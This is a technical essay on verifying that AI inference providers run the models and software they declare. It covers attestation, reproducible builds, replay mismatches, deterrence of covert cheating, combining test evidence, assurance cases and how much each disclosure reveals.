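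Anthropic later committed to a prototype of "provable inference", which would sign a model's outputs so that others could attribute them to a specific set of weights. In a 19 October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic reports that it has built a prototype that runs on production inference and checks that outputs come from particular weights. Anthropic also now signs all its internal token traffic, which has exposed one extremely rare and harmless fault.

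In the update, Anthropic changes the name "provable inference" to "inference verification" because it considers the older term narrower than its aim of high assurance that nobody has altered the stream of tokens. The update doesn't specify a proof system or give error rates. It is therefore evidence that a large provider can run such checks on a live service, but outsiders can't yet use them to verify a reply.

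A valid signature on a token shows only that the token hasn't changed since someone with the key signed it. If a faulty top-k search had already picked the wrong token, the signature would still be valid.

### What each method takes on trust

An attestation shows that a particular program started on a genuine chip and, if the program hashes its weights, which weights it loaded. It doesn't show that the program is correct. Engine Y would pass every time, because its fault is part of the software that the auditor expects to find. A measurement taken at start-up also can't detect an attacker who later exploits a bug to change the program's behaviour in memory.

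| Part | Full proof | Attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Specification, as equations or as a program | Trusted | Trusted |
| Auditor's checking program and the cryptography | Trusted | Trusted |
| Serving engine, kernels and closed libraries | Not needed | Trusted |
| Compilers | Not needed | Trusted |
| Arithmetic of the processor and GPU | Not needed | Trusted |
| Chip maker's keys and firmware | Not needed | Trusted |
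| Protection from physical tampering | Not needed | Trusted |
| Party that generated the public parameters | Trusted in some schemes | Not needed |

Full proofs would slow a provider down much more than attestation, but they are much more useful to an auditor who suspects the provider. For an honest provider that wants to rule out a wrong model file or an unapproved software version, attestation may be enough.

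### From the attested binary to the source code

An attestation contains a hash of compiled software, but an auditor normally reads source code, so the auditor has to know which hash that source code should produce when compiled. The auditor can't rely on the provider alone for this hash, because a provider that wanted to run different code could give that code's hash instead.

The auditor can instead compile the source code and hash the result, but this works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code, tools and instructions always produce the same bytes. Many builds aren't, because compilers and packaging tools can insert the time or folder names, or put files in a varying order. If the provider's copy contains the time 12:00:01 and the auditor's contains 12:00:02, the hashes will be completely different, and the auditor can't tell from them whether the time or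 the sampling code caused the difference.

With a reproducible build, the procedure is straightforward:

1. The provider publishes the source code, the exact versions of the tools and the build instructions.
2. The auditor reads the code, builds it on a trusted machine and works out the measurement that the finished image should produce.
3. The auditor compares this value with the one in the attestation.

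Schnabl and colleagues publish their enclave image, build scripts and hashes so that anyone can rebuild the test environment. For a closed engine, the provider could let the auditor do this on the provider's premises. Alternatively, the provider could compile the code inside an enclave and sign the hashes of the source and the binary, as the Schnabl prototype does for quantization. The auditor would then have to trust that enclave.

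A match also makes a proof about the visible code more useful, since it links the code proved correct to the software on the machine. The compiler must still be trusted, because an auditor who uses the same compiler reproduces its mistakes. If the driver compiles some kernels after start-up, the measurement covers the driver's compiler but not the machine code it produces.

The auditor also cannot rebuild cuBLAS or the closed parts of the driver without their source code. The build has to include them as precompiled files, and the auditor can confirm only that they are the same files the vendor distributed. If the vendor's version of cuBLAS left out the last eight products of a sum, attestation would not detect the error.

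## What a mismatch shows and how evidence combines

When an auditor replays a reply and gets different bits, the mismatch alone isn't enough to identify the cause. A memory chip in the provider's machine may have flipped a bit, the serving software may have a bug, the auditor's tool may be faulty, or the provider may have misreported what it ran. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya calls the task of telling these causes apart the attribution problem.

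In Cankaya's treaty design, devices on the network cables hash the traffic and send the auditor only the hashes. The auditor later picks some of the hashes at random, and the provider brings the original data to a group of isolated computers on its own site. The provider, the auditor and a third party each supply one computer that they trust. These computers recompute the chosen requests and release a verdict only if they agree. The process can fail in three ways:

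- The data are missing or don't match their hash. The provider has then failed the check outright.
- The recomputed output differs from the recorded one. Either the declared configuration was false, the equipment had a technical problem, or the request was not what the provider claimed.
- The computers disagree with one another. No verdict comes out, and the disagreement itself triggers an investigation.

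A lost disk could cause the first failure as easily as a lie could. A rule that holds the provider responsible in either case doesn't establish which one happened, but it gives the provider a reason to keep good backups.

Exact replay rules out rounding as an explanation, but the four causes above remain possible. The size of a mismatch helps identify the cause. In Cankaya's experiments, quantization and numerical precision changed the results most, followed by the attention code and the GPU product. Batch size and the split across GPUs had smaller effects. The effects also added up approximately, so correcting one wrong setting in the emulator consistently shrank the remaining error. An auditor can therefore test explanations one at a time. If replaying with 8-bit weights removes the mismatch completely, undeclared quantization is a very good explanation.

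Random hardware errors are rare. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies, which found up to one and up to thirty transient memory errors per billion device-hours. At the higher rate, 10,000 devices would have two or three a year. The paper suggests redoing the computation when a large discrepancy appears. This resolves the discrepancy if the error happened on the auditor's machine. If the error happened during the original run, every repetition will give the same result, and it will differ from the record, just as if the provider had falsified that one reply. The auditor then has to look at how often such cases occur and whether they come from the same machine. A defective chip can cause far more errors than these rates suggest, as the developers of EigenAI found with faulty memory.

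### A provider that cheats only if it can stay hidden

The covert adversary that Cankaya assumes is a model from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell. For such a provider, cheating doesn't pay when

*d* × *C* > *G*,

where *d* is the probability of detection, *C* the cost of getting caught and *G* the expected gain. If cheating would gain a provider 1 million dollars and getting caught would cost it 50 million, a detection probability above 2 per cent is enough to deter it. A provider that cheats repeatedly must also escape every time. With a 2 per cent risk each time, it has an 87 per cent chance of at least one detection in 100 attempts.

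The calculation assumes that detection leads to a penalty. If the provider can pass off half of the detected cases as malfunctions, the required detection probability doubles to 4 per cent. But if the auditor treats every malfunction as cheating, Cankaya expects false positives to make the agreement collapse quickly. The system overview warns against escalating on ambiguous technical signs, citing the overconfident assessments of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction.

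Deterrence can fail because a provider can practise on a private copy of the monitoring equipment and attack the real one only when a method works reliably. It also fails against a provider that no longer minds getting caught, for example because it is about to leave the agreement.

Frequent false alarms can also lead auditors to ignore real ones. With 3,000 checks a day and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, an auditor gets about 30 false alarms daily. After months of tracing them to harmless causes, the auditor may stop investigating properly. A provider could then cheat just enough to add two alarms a day, well within the normal daily variation of five or six either way.

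Cankaya would have the parties test the system beforehand to learn its typical false positives and their causes, and agree on a budget for faults, because a computer that fails on purpose can leak one bit of secret information each time. A provider could still cheat within the budget, but long-term records can help reveal it. Over 100 days, the two extra alarms a day add up to 200, while random variation in the total is only about 55. The auditor would notice the excess as long as the normal rate is stable and someone counts the alarms nobody investigated.

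### Disclosure that ends in an answer

Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on a series of disclosures that always ends in a finding of technical error or malice, but does not specify the procedure. Baker and colleagues list responses to ambiguous findings from least to most severe. The auditor first asks for clarification, perhaps through a standing commission of experts like those in arms control. A focused investigation follows, then more intrusive methods, including having people read the provider's code. In extreme cases, the auditor could demand that the provider switch off some or all of its machines. Partial penalties would deter a provider from splitting a serious violation into many small, ambiguous ones.

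This list doesn't guarantee an answer, because a provider could delay, lose records or produce new ones to fit its story. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a partial remedy called cryptographic escrow. The provider publishes a commitment to its records in advance and opens particular parts later, so it can't change them after a dispute begins. The records could still have been false from the start, so Harack and colleagues recommend opening some at random or letting the other side choose which to open.

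A procedure for handling a replay mismatch might assume that the provider has already committed to the configuration, the routing record and a hash of each layer's output.

1. The auditor repeats the recomputation on a second machine with separately written software. If the result now matches the record, the auditor's first tool was at fault.
2. The provider opens the committed configuration for that request. If the auditor had used a wrong batch size, replaying with the committed one should reproduce the reported bits.
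3. The provider opens the layer hashes. By halving the range each time, the auditor can find the first layer that differs in a 36-layer model with at most six comparisons.
4. Inspectors examine the code for that layer and the machine's error log on the provider's premises.

Each step exposes more than the one before, and most cases should end early. The agreement needs a deadline and a default verdict for each step. If the provider can't open a commitment, the verdict is that the provider has failed. If the error log shows a memory fault at the time of the mismatch and the mismatch doesn't recur on another machine, the verdict is technical error.

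Undeclared software is harder to judge because a careless engineer and a dishonest one can leave the same files. The parties could agree to treat a first case as a mistake and a repeat after a warning as deliberate. They will sometimes be wrong about intent, but the rule ends the dispute.

### How much one flag proves

If few deployments deviate from their specifications, many of those flagged by even a very accurate test may be compliant. For example, if 1 per cent of 10,000 deployments deviate, a test that detects 99 per cent of deviations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of compliant deployments will flag 99 of the 100 deviating deployments and 99 of the 9,900 compliant ones. A flagged deployment then has a 50 per cent chance of deviating.

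Suppose the auditor then runs a second test with the same error rates on the 198 flagged deployments:

| | Deviating, flagged by both | Honest, flagged by both | Chance that a deployment flagged by both deviates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second test is independent | 98 | 1 | 99% |
| Second test repeats nine in ten of the first test's false alarms | 98 | 89 | 52% |
| Second test makes exactly the same errors | 99 | 99 | 50% |

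Each independent flag multiplies the odds of a deviation by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, here 99. The odds start at 1 to 99, become 1 to 1 after one flag and reach 99 to 1 after two. The result depends heavily on the starting odds, which nobody has measured. If one deployment in 1,000 deviates, the chance of a deviation is 9 per cent after one flag and 91 per cent after two independent flags.

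Shared blind spots also weaken the evidence from a pass. The first test misses one of the 100 deviating deployments and correctly passes 9,801 honest ones. A deployment that passes therefore has about a 1 in 9,800 chance of deviating. Passing a second, independent test lowers this to about 1 in 970,000. If the second test can't detect the fault that the first one missed, the chance stays at about 1 in 9,800.

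These percentages are the probability that a deployment deviates from the specification for any reason. Even when that probability is 99 per cent, the provider may be honest and have loaded the wrong file by mistake.

### Independence and shared components

Two tests are statistically independent if, once an auditor knows whether and how the deployment deviates, the result of one gives no information about the result of the other. Auditors can rarely measure this because they would need many deployments with known faults. Listing the components that each test relies on is easier. Two tests are independent for a given fault if no single component could make both tests wrong about that fault.

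Token-DiFR and cross-entropy apply different formulas to numbers from the same reference model. If the auditor has loaded the wrong chat template into that model, both tests may flag an honest provider. Running Token-DiFR again on fresh replies reduces random variation but doesn't correct the template. Nearly every method also relies on the same specification. If the specification leaves out the chat template, a provider using a bad one can pass a dozen tests.

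Harack and colleagues illustrate the benefit of independence with two mechanisms that a cheating provider could evade with probabilities of 20 and 5 per cent. If the mechanisms are fully independent, the provider evades both with probability 0.2 × 0.05, or 1 per cent. But if there is a 4 per cent chance that the provider can forge a log that both mechanisms use, and the 20 and 5 per cent already include that chance, the probability of evading both is about 4.2 per cent. Adding the weaker mechanism to the stronger one then lowers the probability of evasion only from 5 to 4.2 per cent, instead of to 1 per cent.

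Copies of the same equipment protect against random failures but not against design flaws. SAFER PATH, a design for computing safely on chips that may contain hidden sabotage, relies on physically different processors, but its prototype used 30 identical cores on one chip. A flaw in the common core design could have affected all 30. To avoid shared flaws in the isolated computers in Cankaya's proposal, the parties would need to buy them from different suppliers and limit the code the computers share.

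Baker and colleagues call their six layers of treaty verification "largely independent". The layers include features built into chips, devices on network cables, power sensors and whistleblowers. A whistleblower and a power sensor share hardly any components. But a test must also be able to detect the fault. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes power measurements as noisy and coarse, which helps protect secrets. A wrong chat template would probably leave no recognisable trace in them.

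### Five faults and six methods

The two tables below compare the methods covered so far on five faults. The provider's declaration names the correct configuration unless an entry says otherwise. The first table covers methods that check individual replies.

| Fault | Statistical comparison with a reference | Exact replay with the declared software | Full cryptographic proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared quantization | Yes, with enough tokens: lower precision raises the scores | Yes: the bits differ | Yes, if the equations fix the precision: the output doesn't satisfy them |
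| Misrouting | Sometimes: the sample must include misrouted requests, and the other server must answer differently | Sometimes: an accurate log produces a match, but it names the wrong server | Only if the equations include the setting that differs |
| Miscompilation at certain batch sizes | Yes, if sampled replies ran at those sizes and the reference did not | No: the same program at the same batch size repeats the fault | Yes, if the equations include the affected step |
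| Bug in a library that both sides use | No: both sides make the same error | No: replay repeats the error | Yes: the proof doesn't rely on the library |
| Wrong chat template | Yes: the reference reads a different prompt | Only if replay starts from the messages and not from the recorded tokens | Only if the equations include the template |

The second table covers methods that examine the software or its parts.

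| Fault | Proof about visible kernels | Laboratory tests of closed components | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared quantization | No: the proof holds for any weights | No: a copy in a laboratory can't show which weights are live | Yes, if the measurement includes the weights |
| Misrouting | No: the router is outside the kernels | No: the fault is in the live service | Yes, if the signed data include the server's settings and tie the server to the reply |
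| Miscompilation at certain batch sizes | No, if the faulty compiler runs after the stage that the proof covers | Sometimes: the test needs the same batch size and neighbouring operations | No: the faulty program is the one the auditor expects |
| Bug in a library that both sides use | No: the proof assumes that the library is correct | Yes, if an independent check such as Freivalds' covers the affected sizes | No: the file is the vendor's genuine library |
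| Wrong chat template | No: the template reaches the kernels as data | No: the fault is in the live service | Yes, if the measurement includes the template |

Exact replay and attestation both miss the miscompilation and the library bug, even though they work very differently, so an auditor who uses both still needs an independent second implementation. A full cryptographic proof has the fewest gaps, but it takes so much computation that it can usually cover only a sample of replies.

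Combining results also helps the auditor find the cause of a mismatch. If exact replay matches but a second implementation clearly disagrees, the provider has probably reported its software accurately and one of the two implementations has a bug. If replay fails although a valid attestation covers the weights, the auditor can look first at the log, the hardware and any software the attestation doesn't cover.

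### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system has a stated property. It breaks the main claim into smaller claims and gives the evidence for each, along with the unconfirmed assumptions. Engineers write assurance cases for railways and nuclear plants, where no single test can establish safety.

The smaller claims must together imply the main one. Baker and colleagues require the same of their treaty framework, which divides compliance into subgoals. They add that, in practice, no subgoal will hold with certainty, so the conclusion will be probabilistic.

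Suppose a company serves an open-weight model and declares that it uses bf16 weights, a particular version of vLLM and H100 GPUs. It gives an auditor its request log, including seeds and batch sizes. The main claim is that at most 0.1 per cent of last month's replies departed from this specification.

| Claim | Evidence | Open assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The specification covers everything that affects a reply | Both sides have reviewed the list of settings, including the template and context length | Nobody has overlooked a setting |
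| The log contains every request | All 500 requests that the auditor sent under other names appear in it | The provider couldn't recognise those requests |
| Each request went to a suitable server | The log names a server for each request, and attestations give the servers' settings | The server named is the one that replied |
| The declared configuration produced the replies | 3,000 randomly chosen replies replayed without a mismatch | The provider couldn't predict the choice, and replay would expose any departure |
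| The declared software meets the specification | A separately written CPU version agrees within a tolerance on requests at every batch size in use | The two versions share no mistake, and no fault hides within the tolerance or in untested conditions |

The fourth row has the best-supported number. 3,000 checks without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that at most 0.1 per cent of replies would fail, according to the sampling table in the system overview. This limit covers only faults that replay can detect, so the main claim also depends on the fifth row.

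If the auditor is 95 per cent sure of each of the five claims, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 77 per cent. However the doubts are related, the chance is at least 75 per cent, because five 5 per cent chances of error add up to 25 per cent at most. An auditor would therefore gain more by strengthening the evidence for the weakest claim than by replaying another 10,000 replies.

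Harack and colleagues point out that a claim about a digital system usually depends on trust in every layer beneath it, from the application down to the hardware's supply chain. Some cryptographic proofs are the main exception. An assurance case for an ordinary service will therefore always include many assumptions.

The format doesn't prevent wishful thinking. A provider that writes its own case has a strong incentive to choose favourable evidence and play down its assumptions, so someone else should look for objections. The case also goes out of date. For example, a new CUDA version can invalidate the comparison in the last row, which the auditor then has to repeat.

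### Which disclosures settle the most

More disclosure would remove many of those assumptions, but it can also harm the provider. Harack and colleagues call this conflict the transparency-security tradeoff when it applies to states. An inspector who counts weapons at a military base may also learn where the base is vulnerable. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers could use what inspections revealed about his security apparatus against him.

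According to Harack and colleagues, the severity of the conflict depends on how sensitive the information is, how much irrelevant information comes with it, and how much the other side already knows. A check that revealed only compliance might involve no conflict. They note that companies face a similar problem, and they expect methods that satisfy armies and intelligence agencies to protect most commercial secrets too.

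Baker and colleagues consider how much information a check releases. A yes-or-no verdict is one bit, while a large model's weights can take up terabytes. Outputs of a few kilobytes can't contain the weights but could reveal an algorithm or some of a user's data.

Applied to inference, this gives a rough ranking of what a provider could disclose:

| Disclosure | What it helps to settle | What it exposes |
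|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the weights, software and template | Whether any of them changed after an evaluation | The dates of updates |
| Sampling seed | Whether each token was the right draw, if the auditor has the weights | Very little |
| A label for the server that replied, with its settings | Misrouting | Some details of how the service works |
| Batch size at each pass | Whether a mismatch comes from the batch | How busy the service is |
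| Yes-or-no verdict from isolated computers | Whether the declared configuration produced a reply, even for a closed model | One bit per check, if the isolation holds |
| Source code | Faults in the visible software | Trade secrets |
| Weights | Lets the auditor run the model on a trusted stack | The model itself |

For an open-weight model, the first four rows offer the most evidence relative to what the provider must disclose, because the auditor already has the weights, the most sensitive item. For a closed model, hashes plus verdicts from isolated computers would let the auditor verify far more than publishing some of the source code would, and the provider would keep its weights private. A provider that considers its batch sizes sensitive could reveal them only to those computers.

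Nobody has yet shown that such isolation works between determined opponents. Harack and colleagues say it is not fully clear that the two sides could build a data centre that both can trust, and Baker and colleagues expect that a capable state could get around the technical layers until research advances substantially. A commercial auditor faces weaker opponents and may accept weaker isolation. Each added mechanism can also create another route for leaks, so combining many tests may increase both certainty and the risk of leaks.

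Answering a narrower question can require less disclosure. According to Baker and colleagues, an auditor checking that a company runs the model it claims to run only has to verify the declared computations. Enforcing a treaty that banned certain uses would also require a search for hidden data centres.

Later disclosure is possible only if someone has kept the records. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data costs about 0.01 per cent as much as running the model on it, so privacy is the main obstacle. Some customers pay for services that keep no data. The provider could delete records after a few days if no discrepancy appears, or large customers could keep their own records. The auditor could also use hashes to choose requests before seeing their content, so that the provider stores only those requests and deletes the rest.
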